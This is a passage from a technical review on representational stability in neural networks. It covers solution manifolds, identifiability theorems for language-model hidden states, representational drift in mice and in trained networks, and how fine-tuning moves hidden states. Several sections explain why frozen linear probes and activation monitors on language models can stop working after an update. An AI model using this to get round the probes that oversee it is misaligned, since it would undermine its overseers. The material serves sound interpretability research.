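These transformations are only examples. Working out how much freedom there is in total requires a network simple enough that every solution can be described. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study the two-layer linear network, which computes xW₁W₂ and has hidden state xW₁. They derive a formula for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data. Together these pairs form a continuous surface in the space of weights, called the solution manifold. The formula holds for any training data and any learning algorithm, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

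Inserting Q and Q⁻¹ accounts for part of the manifold. The rest comes from inputs that don't affect the output on the training data. Suppose a network predicts house prices from floor area, door colour and number of lifts. Floor area affects the price, door colour varies but has no effect, and the number of lifts is zero for every house. The hidden layer can represent door colour at any strength, as long as the readout cancels it. The weights on the number of lifts can take any value, because in training they are always multiplied by zero.

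Braun and colleagues divide the manifold into four classes, each of which minimises a different quantity while keeping the training error at its minimum. They define the geometry of a representation H as its similarity matrix HHᵀ, which contains the dot products between hidden states. CKA also uses this matrix.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Is the similarity matrix fixed? | Which noise it withstands best |
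|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no | neither |
| Least-squares | size of the overall map W₁W₂ | no | noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation norm | size of the hidden states and the readout weights | yes | noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight norm | size of both weight matrices | yes | noise in the inputs |

("Size" here is the sum of squared entries. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the last two classes coincide and withstand both kinds of noise.)

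In the first two classes, the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues trained a network to place items in a family tree, then found a solution with minimal error in which the items' hidden states trace the outline of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic. In the two minimum-norm classes, the data completely determine the similarity matrix, which makes the representation task-specific. For the family tree, the minimum-representation-norm solution gives items similar hidden states when they are close in the tree. The minimum-weight-norm solution also reflects similarities among the inputs.

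Hidden states can rotate without changing their similarity matrix, so keeping the matrix fixed doesn't ensure that a frozen reader will still work. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden states, then took a random walk on the manifold, changing the weights in small steps that left the network's output on the training data the same. The frozen decoder's error rose quickly. The walks also cast doubt on common methods of comparing networks. How well linear regression could predict one network's hidden states from another's depended mainly on the class of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

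The last column of the table is relevant to why real networks might end up in one class rather than another. In the earlier example, the first hidden unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, with ab = 1. For an input of 1, random errors of variance σ² in each weight add about (a² + b²)σ² to the expected squared error of the output. This is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but 9.1σ² when they are 3 and 1/3. Noise in the input is multiplied by ab, which is 1 in both cases.

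In general, input noise adds an error that depends only on the overall map W₁W₂, so the error is the same for all networks that implement that map, whatever their hidden states. Weight noise adds an error that grows with the size of the hidden states and the readout weights, so carrying door colour through the hidden layer increases the error even if the readout cancels it perfectly. Like the error from input noise, performance on new data depends only on the overall map, so good generalisation is not evidence of a task-specific representation.

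### Nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although nobody has a complete formula for their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then adjusted it until its hidden states for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. The output probabilities could still change, so this preserved behaviour only in the weaker sense of giving the same answers. In a separate test, they used only transformations that leave the outputs exactly unchanged, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding neurons with no outgoing weights. These were enough to make the task's structure no longer visible in the similarity matrix. Networks altered in these ways lost accuracy faster than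 the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving transformations changes the hidden states only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The similarity matrix is then a sum of two parts, one from features the function needs and one from features that have no net effect on the output.

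Activity that doesn't affect a network's output can outweigh the activity that does in a similarity matrix. Theiss and colleagues started with a two-neuron network that solves XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They added a neuron from a network that solves XOR in a different way, gave it no outgoing weight, then duplicated it and scaled it up. The first network's similarity matrix became more like the other network's, although the function it computed stayed exactly the same.

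Wider layers have room for more such features. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and similar activations, the range of similarity scores a network can have with a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If the number of reference inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the scores can usually come arbitrarily close to perfect positive or negative correlation with any reference. But for 1,000 reference inputs, the proof guarantees those extremes only with about half a million extra neurons, so real layers may have considerably less room.

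Training also doesn't find every solution that exists. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can restore a unique similarity matrix, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Gradient descent tends to favour small-norm solutions to some extent, and many developers add a penalty on large weights. Both would narrow the range of geometries but still allow rotations where the architecture does. Whether the randomness of training moves networks along the solution manifold is a question for research on representational drift.

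### When identical outputs do constrain the last layer

A digit classifier has ten outputs and may have a thousand hidden neurons, so the activations of those neurons can easily change without affecting the outputs. A language model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, usually many more than there are numbers in its hidden state, so identical outputs constrain the hidden state much more strongly.

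To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, f(x)·g(y) for every token y, where f(x) is the model's final hidden state for input x and g(y) is a learned vector called the unembedding. It then converts the logits to probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out a known theorem for models of this form. Suppose two models have hidden states of the same size, f(x) and f′(x), and assign the same probability to every token for every input. If one of them satisfies a condition called diversity, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

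Diversity means that the model uses its whole hidden space. If each hidden state has D numbers, there must be D inputs whose hidden states are linearly independent after subtracting the hidden state of some reference input. The unembeddings of D tokens must also be linearly independent after subtracting the unembedding of a reference token y₀, which requires at least D + 1 tokens. GPT-2 plausibly meets the condition, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its hidden states have at most a few thousand numbers.

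The proof is short. The probabilities determine the differences between logits:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Writing this for D tokens gives Lᵀf(x), where the columns of L are the vectors g(y) − g(y₀). If the two models agree on all probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. The diversity condition guarantees that D tokens can be chosen to make L invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input.

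The theorem is consistent with the elephants because the MNIST network has far too few outputs to meet the diversity condition. A neuron with no outgoing weights also violates the condition in any network, because the unembeddings then never vary along its axis. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees information stability but not reader stability, because A can be any rotation or stretch.

### When outputs are only nearly the same

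Updates rarely leave every probability unchanged, so the practical question is whether nearly equal outputs force nearly equivalent hidden states. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)), averaged over inputs. Much of training also minimises this quantity, directly or indirectly.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates their hidden states. Their construction starts with a classifier whose unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's hidden state lies closest to the unembedding of its own label. The second model shuffles the labels among the directions and moves each cluster of hidden states along with its label. Every input is still closest to the right unembedding, but the clusters have new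 neighbours, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. As ρ grows, the hidden states in both models stay fixed, but both models put nearly all their probability on the right label, so the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Behaviour can stay nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence, because KL gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model gives a picture "cat" with probability 0.998, "dog" with 0.0019 and "truck" with 0.0001, and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0053. If both small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the divergence would be a thousand times smaller too, but the log-probabilities of "dog" would still differ by 2.9 between the models. In the theorem above, differences in log-probability determine the hidden states.

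In a simulation of the construction, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two models' hidden states never rose above 0.001.

The evidence from trained networks is weaker than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional hidden states so that they could plot them. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their hidden states had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.13, nearly as large as the loss itself, so this pair shows only that equally good networks can have different hidden states.

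### Distances that do give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues also propose a distance between output distributions that does constrain the hidden states. For each label, they divide each model's log-probabilities by how much that label's log-probability, relative to a reference label, varies across inputs. They then subtract one model's scaled values from the other's and take the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. They repeat the calculation with inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest of these standard deviations over the chosen labels and inputs, or a lightly weighted difference between the scaling factors if that is larger. Because the distance uses logarithms, a change in an unlikely label counts as much as a change in a likely one.

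If this log-likelihood variance distance is at most ε, then a measure of dissimilarity between the hidden states, in the coordinates Lᵀf(x), is at most 2Dε, where D is the number of hidden dimensions. The dissimilarity is zero when the two sets of states differ only by a rotation after each coordinate is scaled to unit variance. Values near 1 mean that the states share little, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2D). For two-dimensional hidden states this limit is 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair was above it, at about 1.55. For 4,096 dimensions the limit would be about 0.0001.

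Their width experiment suggests a link well outside that range. They trained small networks to classify points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with layers of 16 to 256 neurons and twenty random starts for each setting, and kept the networks that scored above 90 percent. Wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance, with less variation between pairs, and their hidden states were also more alike. Training apparently didn't use the extra room for arbitrary geometry that width provides, at least in these small problems, although Theiss and colleagues' result might lead one to expect wider networks to differ more.

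A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits after centring them to sum to zero for each input. If this distance is d, the mean canonical correlation between the models' final hidden states is at least 1 − d²/(Dμ), where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of their D main directions.

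KL divergence can also bound this distance, but only if every label's probability is at least some τ > 0. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens as labels, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is more than 23 million, and in practice a low KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about the distance.

The follow-up also shows what this can mean for a probe. Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimising KL. The researchers trained teachers on images of birds from 33 classes, each with a labelled attribute such as crest colour, then trained students either on KL or on the difference in logits. They fitted new linear probes to each network to detect the attribute:

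| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Probe accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.03 on the attribute. The KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming birds but had lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe could extract. This is a failure of information stability, so refitting the probe wouldn't help. However, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the KL students did, so part of the gap may reflect how well each kind of training converged. Nielsen and colleagues have yet to repeat the experiment on language models, and they note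 that matching logits could also make a student copy noise in the teacher's logits for unlikely labels.

All of these guarantees concern only the last layer, where the hidden state is multiplied by the unembeddings. No corresponding theorem exists for earlier layers, so the guarantees don't apply to a monitor that uses activations from the middle of a network, even if the outputs are identical.

### The argument that hard tasks force alignment

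One could extend the guarantee to earlier layers by arguing that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins called this the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*, partly to explain why artificial networks resemble brains.

The first theorem applies to two ReLU networks whose states, measured before the activation function, match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) at two adjacent layers. Individual neurons in the earlier layer must then match one to one, apart from order and scale. This is because a ReLU neuron puts a kink in the next layer's response where its input crosses zero, and an affine map can't remove a kink. If the next layers match, their kinks must be in the same places, so the neurons that produce them must match too.

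This works only for neurons that the task uses, meaning those whose inputs fall on both sides of zero and whose outgoing weights aren't all zero. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the fewest used neurons with which any network of that architecture could solve it. If the task needs at least 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60 percent of the layer's neurons must match.

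The second theorem concerns two networks whose last layers match up to an affine map. If no layer contains redundant neurons, the earlier layers must match too, one after another back from the output. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It can fail for a vanishingly small share of all possible weights. For language models with identical outputs, linear identifiability could supply the match at the last layer. When the outputs are only close in KL divergence, Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows that the last layers may not match in this way.

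The result also has a version for approximate matches, but the permitted error can grow with each layer, going back through the network. If it grew by a factor of 1.5 per layer, thirty layers would multiply it by almost 200,000. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the factors for real architectures. They also leave open whether training might lead networks towards the exceptional weights, though they see no reason to expect it.

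The main dispute is whether large trained networks are close to minimal. Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for overparameterised networks unless something else, such as a preference for small weights, narrows the range of solutions. Developers tend to use larger models for harder tasks, so the variety of solutions need not shrink as tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant measure is the share of a layer's neurons that the task needs, not the total number of parameters. Language models keep getting better at prediction as they grow, and Yamins and Nayebi take this as evidence that the extra capacity is useful. They guess that the needed share is often moderate or high, and propose measuring it by pruning layers or retraining narrower ones.

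The compression results fit either view. Removing a quarter of Llama-2 70B's parameters with little loss in performance means the model wasn't strictly minimal, but three quarters of them remained. The two groups largely agree on the mathematics. Yamins and Nayebi accept that duplicated or rescaled neurons can make the similarity matrices of functionally identical networks look arbitrarily different, and they draw on Theiss and colleagues' work to separate out the part the task determines.

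Even if contravariance holds for transformers, it would do little to keep a frozen probe working. Yamins and Nayebi find that neurons in the feed-forward blocks should match one to one, but a retrained model could still have them in a different order. They expect the residual stream, where most probes operate, to match only up to an affine map. A new probe should then be able to find what the old one found, but the old one would need to be realigned before it could be used on the retrained model.

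## Do internal states drift in brains and networks whose behaviour is stable?

The solution manifold allows a network's hidden states to change without changing its output, but does not require them to change. Brains appear to undergo such changes, at least in some regions. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for a gradual change in the activity that the same stimulus or task evokes while behaviour stays stable. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) adds that the changes must accumulate. Attention, arousal and chance also make neurons respond differently from one trial to the next, but those differences average out over time, whereas drift takes the activity further and further from where it started.

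### Two experiments in mice

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end for a reward. For about a month, while the mice performed almost perfectly, the researchers imaged the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps connect what an animal sees to what it does. The task depended on this area, since silencing it in other mice cut their accuracy from about 85 percent to just above chance.

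On any one day, about 29 percent of active neurons carried information about which kind of trial the mouse was on, but the neurons that did so kept changing. Among those the researchers could identify on at least 15 days, only about 2 percent were informative every time. Yet a decoder trained afresh each day performed about equally well throughout, so the information was stable even though its coordinates changed. The overall level of activity and the correlations between neurons also stayed much the same.

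Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found a more complete turnover of odour responses in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. They cemented electrodes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days, presenting four or eight neutral odours every eight days. Only 2.8 percent of the neurons kept stable responses. The size of a neuron's response to an odour explained 94 percent of the variance in its response later the same day, 52 percent after eight days, and 8 percent after 32 days.

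They also trained a linear classifier to identify the odour from the first day's activity and left it unchanged, like a frozen probe. With only the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff as input, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 33 percent over the 32 days, where guessing would give 25 percent. The accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on the same day fell only slightly.

These mice weren't performing a task, so the evidence for stable behaviour comes from a separate experiment with five mice. The researchers paired one odour with a foot shock, and the animals kept retreating from it for the rest of the study. The population's response to that odour still turned by about 1.2 degrees per day, similar to the 1.0 degrees for neutral odours. The mice may have recognised the odour without relying on their drifting piriform activity, because other brain areas also receive signals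 from the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that odour responses there stay relatively stable over months.

The speed of drift varies a lot between brain areas and species. According to van der Veldt and colleagues' review, it is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in areas close to sensory input or motor output. Researchers have reported drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. But bats flying fixed routes have very stable spatial responses, and some face-selective neurons in monkeys keep their preferences for months. In zebra finches, song-control neurons show drift during solitary practice but hardly any during a performance.

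But activity in brain regions close to the senses or to movement can also drift. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days as mice ran through a maze. Activity decorrelated in all four regions they recorded, including the motor and somatosensory cortex.

### How the rest of the brain could cope

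A brain area that receives input from a drifting population has the same problem as a frozen probe. Redundancy may be part of the solution. In the parietal cortex, neurons often gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only about 5 percent switched to preferring the other kind. If a decoder counts certain neurons as evidence for "left" and half of them fall silent, the evidence gets weaker but still favours "left".

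Driscoll and colleagues found that a decoder trained on one day stayed above chance on later days and did better with more neurons. They note that this doesn't require the changes to be coordinated. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random change is nearly at right angles to a given decoder's direction, so it has little effect on the decoder's score. The errors still built up over the weeks.

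A fixed readout could work better if drift left the differences it relies on unchanged. Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, recorded from the hippocampus for 32 days while mice explored enclosures of different shapes. The changes over time were at right angles to the differences between the responses to each enclosure. The drift was roughly like adding the same vector to every response, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A readout tuned to those differences at one time could therefore still tell the enclosures apart weeks later.

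The piriform cortex gave the opposite result. Schoonover and colleagues measured how similar the neural responses to different odours were to one another, and compared these similarities across days. The mismatch grew gradually and approached the level they got by shuffling the odour labels. A rotation would have left the similarities almost unchanged, so no rotation could undo this drift. They had chosen very different odours, and the relationships among similar ones may be more stable.

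The remaining possibility is that downstream areas keep readjusting. The parietal code changed little overnight, so they could in principle keep up by making small corrections. They would need some signal to guide those corrections, such as reward or a replay of earlier experiences. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal might lose associations it doesn't practise, because the downstream areas would fall too far behind the changing code.

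### Recording errors, behaviour, learning and noise

Apparent drift could arise because researchers lose track of which neuron is which. Schoonover and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The shape of a neuron's electrical signal had a median correlation of 0.97 between the first and last days, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. More convincingly, responses to odours presented daily drifted at 0.4 degrees per day, while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted at 0.9 degrees per day in the same neurons and sessions. Mixing up neurons should have affected both groups of odours similarly.

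Small changes in behaviour are harder to rule out. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that when animals viewed natural images, similar drift occurred in many brain areas, including a part of the hippocampus whose neurons didn't reliably represent the images. The drift there could hardly be a change in how neurons encode images. Running and arousal, which alter activity across the brain, are more likely causes.

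*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* adds that an observer may gradually change how it explores a stimulus. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes how responses in the mouse visual cortex to simple moving stripes were stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. Changes in exploration could explain this difference, because a film offers more to explore.

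Driscoll and colleagues tried to control for behaviour by fitting a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and other features of the task. A model fitted on one day failed weeks later, although the mice behaved in much the same range of ways. This is good evidence that running speed doesn't explain the drift, but such a model can correct only for measured behaviour. Unmeasured behaviour probably accounts for some of the drift in the literature, but it's not clear how much.

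A third explanation is that animals never stop learning. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex keeps storing new odours, such as those of the home cage, and partly overwrites old ones. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift of its representation, but once the exposure stopped, the representation drifted as fast as those of unfamiliar odours.

But results from other areas don't fully fit this pattern. Van der Veldt and colleagues reported that in the hippocampus, returning to the same environment more often sped up drift, while visiting new environments slowed it. When Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice new cues, activity changed more within a session, but day-to-day drift continued at the same rate.

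The last explanation for drift is noise. Synapses, the connections between neurons, form and disappear even when an animal is learning nothing in particular. Uncorrected, this turnover would eventually erase what the animal knows, so van der Veldt and colleagues argue that some other process must be restoring performance. If that process corrected only the harmful changes, the remaining random changes would move the brain along the solution manifold.

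However, noise within an area can't fully explain drift. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited neurons that feed into the hippocampal area CA1, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. They also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes, whereas noise should accumulate continuously.

### Drift from gradient noise

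In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron and weight, so they can study the noise explanation on its own. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce its input. The network updates its weights after every example, with a small penalty γ on large weights. The penalty rules out stretching the hidden states, so they can only rotate as the network moves along the solution manifold.

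Even after training has finished, each example nudges the weights, because no single example matches the average one. A nudge away from the manifold raises the average loss, so later updates pull the weights back. Nothing pulls back a movement along the manifold, so these movements add up to a random walk and the hidden states slowly rotate. For a network exactly on the manifold, the gradient has no component along it. The weights must first stray off the manifold before they can move sideways, which makes the drift slow. With n inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, its rate per training step is

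D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate and D is half the mean squared angle through which a hidden state turns. Halving the learning rate makes the drift eight times slower. With no weight penalty the drift stops altogether, because the network can then reproduce every example perfectly and has nothing left to correct.

The theory also predicts that if one input makes up half of all examples, its hidden state drifts at about 46 percent of the rate of the others, consistent with the slower drift of familiar odours in mice. But the same formulas imply that adding a frequent input speeds up drift for every input. Even the frequent input would drift nearly four times as fast as it would without the repetition, whereas daily exposure in mice slowed drift to less than half its usual rate.

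In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tested the frequency prediction on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", Wilam found the 5 percent of feed-forward neurons that responded to it most strongly and followed this set through two trillion tokens of pretraining. For the 16 elements where Wilam could measure the model's loss on tokens that the grammar determines, this loss levelled off within the first 4 percent of training.

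The sets of neurons kept changing throughout training. Even late in training, about 30 percent of a set was replaced within 20,000 to 30,000 steps, on top of the 16 percent that differed between two measurements of the same checkpoint. New linear probes could still detect the elements almost perfectly. But at the end of training, deleting the neurons that had mattered 4 percent of the way through did not clearly do more damage than deleting random ones.

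Common elements didn't drift more slowly than rare ones, contrary to the theory. Drift also kept slowing at a constant learning rate, whereas simple gradient noise should keep it steady. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 percent later returned, against 17 percent of comparable neurons outside it. Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves among them. But this was one training run of one model, which was still improving on other code, so continued learning could also have contributed to the drift.

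### Drift while learning new tasks

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, studied continued learning directly. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five classes of photographs. After every task they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network, and took the cosine between each image's old and new hidden states. They compared four ways of training, with ten networks for each:

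| Method | Protection for earlier tasks | Outcome | Change in first-task hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | none | learns new tasks, forgets old ones | doesn't count as drift, since behaviour changes too |
| Elastic weight consolidation | penalty for moving weights that mattered before | learns later tasks poorly | almost none |
| Learning without Forgetting | penalty for changing the old outputs | between naive training and replay | gradual, intermediate |
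| Experience replay | stored examples mixed into training | learns new tasks and best retains old ones | gradual, growing with each task |

Under replay, later layers drifted faster than earlier ones. The similarities between images, which Si and Qin compared with CKA, were much more stable than the individual hidden states. The network stayed accurate because replay kept training the later layers on old examples, so they could adjust to changes in earlier layers, which a frozen probe cannot do.

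The same study found a similar pattern in a recurrent network (one that processes its input over time) with 256 units, trained on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. With replay, accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95 percent or higher, but activity over a whole trial had a correlation of only 0.59 between the most widely separated checkpoints. The correlation was slightly higher for the units' average activity, at 0.63, and lower for the time course of individual units, at about 0.43.

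Si and Qin then added a penalty for moving the first task's hidden states during replay. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but the network learned new tasks less well. Drift may therefore be hard to avoid in a network that has to keep learning. But the penalty was strict, because it acted on the vectors themselves and discouraged even a harmless rotation. Si and Qin accept that another kind of penalty might suppress drift with less harm to new learning. They also didn't match the four methods on learning or retention, so we can't tell from the table which feature of a method determines its drift.

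### Different training histories, similar accuracy

Studies of drift compare a network with its earlier self. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) instead compared pairs of networks with different training histories, to see whether identical training would eventually make them alike. The networks in each pair were small image classifiers that started from the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

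Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks' accuracies were at least 97 percent and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. Their hidden states still differed by an average of 0.139 (95 percent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153), measured as 1 minus linear CKA and averaged over two layers. For comparison, the threefold stretch in the earlier four-point example scores 0.22. The matched networks also gave different answers to about 3.1 percent of test images.

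More training didn't reduce the difference between them. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, or 128 passes through the images, the mean difference was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, though with so few pairs the rise could be chance. The difference may have persisted because Mutlu used no weight penalty. Without one, little changes a network's weights once it fits its training images almost perfectly, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model without a penalty.

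The difference didn't depend on splitting the digits into two groups. When the first two tasks both used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, all five pairs matched in accuracy and still differed by 0.162. Replacing ReLU with a variant that lets a small signal through for negative inputs reduced the difference after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The difference fell in all five pairs, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant by conventional tests.

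Mutlu also trained new linear probes to recognise the digits from one hidden layer. With 25 labelled examples per digit, probes on the two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point. With 500 examples the gap was 0.09 points, within the study's half-point margin for equivalence. Both networks therefore retained the class information, but one network's representation may have been slightly easier to learn from when labels were scarce.

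The result is less surprising than the title suggests, because networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. After 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks had error rates of about 1.4 and 1.5 percent, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7 percent of images. If Mutlu calculated these figures on the same images, the disagreement is close to its maximum of 2.9 percent, the sum of the two error rates. The networks in a pair then shared hardly any errors, and we would expect some difference in their hidden states.

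The study also lacks pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence. Without them, it's hard to say how much of the 0.139 comes from task order and how much would appear between any two training runs. The results also come from one small network design and a simple set of digits, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model.

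## How far do a language model's hidden states move when it is updated?

Two updates can move a model's hidden states the same distance through different kinds of change, with different consequences for earlier findings about the model. Splitting the change into a shift, a linear map and a remainder helps distinguish these kinds.

### Shift, linear map and remainder

The shift δ is the average new hidden state minus the average old one. To find the linear map, subtract each version's average from its hidden states, which gives X̃ and Ỹ, and use least squares to find the matrix A that brings X̃A closest to Ỹ. A can be a rotation, but it can also stretch or skew. The remainder E is whatever A fails to predict, so Ỹ = X̃A + E. The squared movement of N inputs then splits exactly:

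‖Y − X‖² = N‖δ‖² + ‖X̃A − X̃‖² + ‖E‖²

There are no cross terms because least squares always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the columns of X̃.

Suppose an update makes all three changes to the hidden states of the four inputs from the earlier examples. It rotates each state by a quarter turn and adds 3 to its first number. It then adds 1 to the second number for inputs 1 and 2, and subtracts 1 from it for inputs 3 and 4.

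| Input | Old | After the turn | After the shift | After the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −1) |

The total squared movement is 48. The shift accounts for 36 of it, the turn for 8 and the remainder for 4.

The largest part of the change here is a shift that moves every hidden state by the same vector δ, and it does the least harm to earlier findings. The shift adds the same amount, w·δ, to every score from a probe w, which can make a fixed threshold inaccurate but doesn't change how the scores rank. The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one also stays the same, because both averages move by δ.

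If an update transforms a layer's hidden states by an invertible linear map A, a finding such as "this layer separates true statements from false ones" still holds, but the published direction w is wrong for the updated model. Replacing w with A⁻¹w, as in the discussion of CCA, corrects every such direction.

The remainder cannot be corrected this way, and it can blur an old distinction or introduce a new one. For example, the second number in the new states separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, which no straight line could do in the old states. A list of what the old layer represented would not include this distinction.

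Few studies report all three parts. Most report the length of the shift, the row-by-row cosine (which mixes all three parts), or CKA (which ignores the shift and any rotation). These limitations apply to the results below.

### Where supervised fine-tuning moves hidden states

Most of the movement happens near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The length of the shift stayed below 1 through most of the network, then rose to more than 12 over the last five layers, partly because hidden states get much larger near the output in both versions.

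*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also used CKA, on four fine-tuned models, and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. These layers turn the hidden state into scores for the next token, so a new style or answer format has to appear by then.

How much the late layers move depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) reports CKA after low-rank fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 7. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA stayed high in the final layer even at the higher ranks. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, it fell as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers.

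It may be possible to predict, before fine-tuning, which layers will move. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA between the layers of a single model to find where the representation changes abruptly with depth. Fine-tuning was most likely to modify the layers at these points.

The effect of preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, is harder to isolate. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning, so comparing a base model with its finished chat version measures the combined effect of both. Zhao and colleagues chose their models partly to avoid this problem.

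### Reinforcement learning: two very different results

Much recent work on reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

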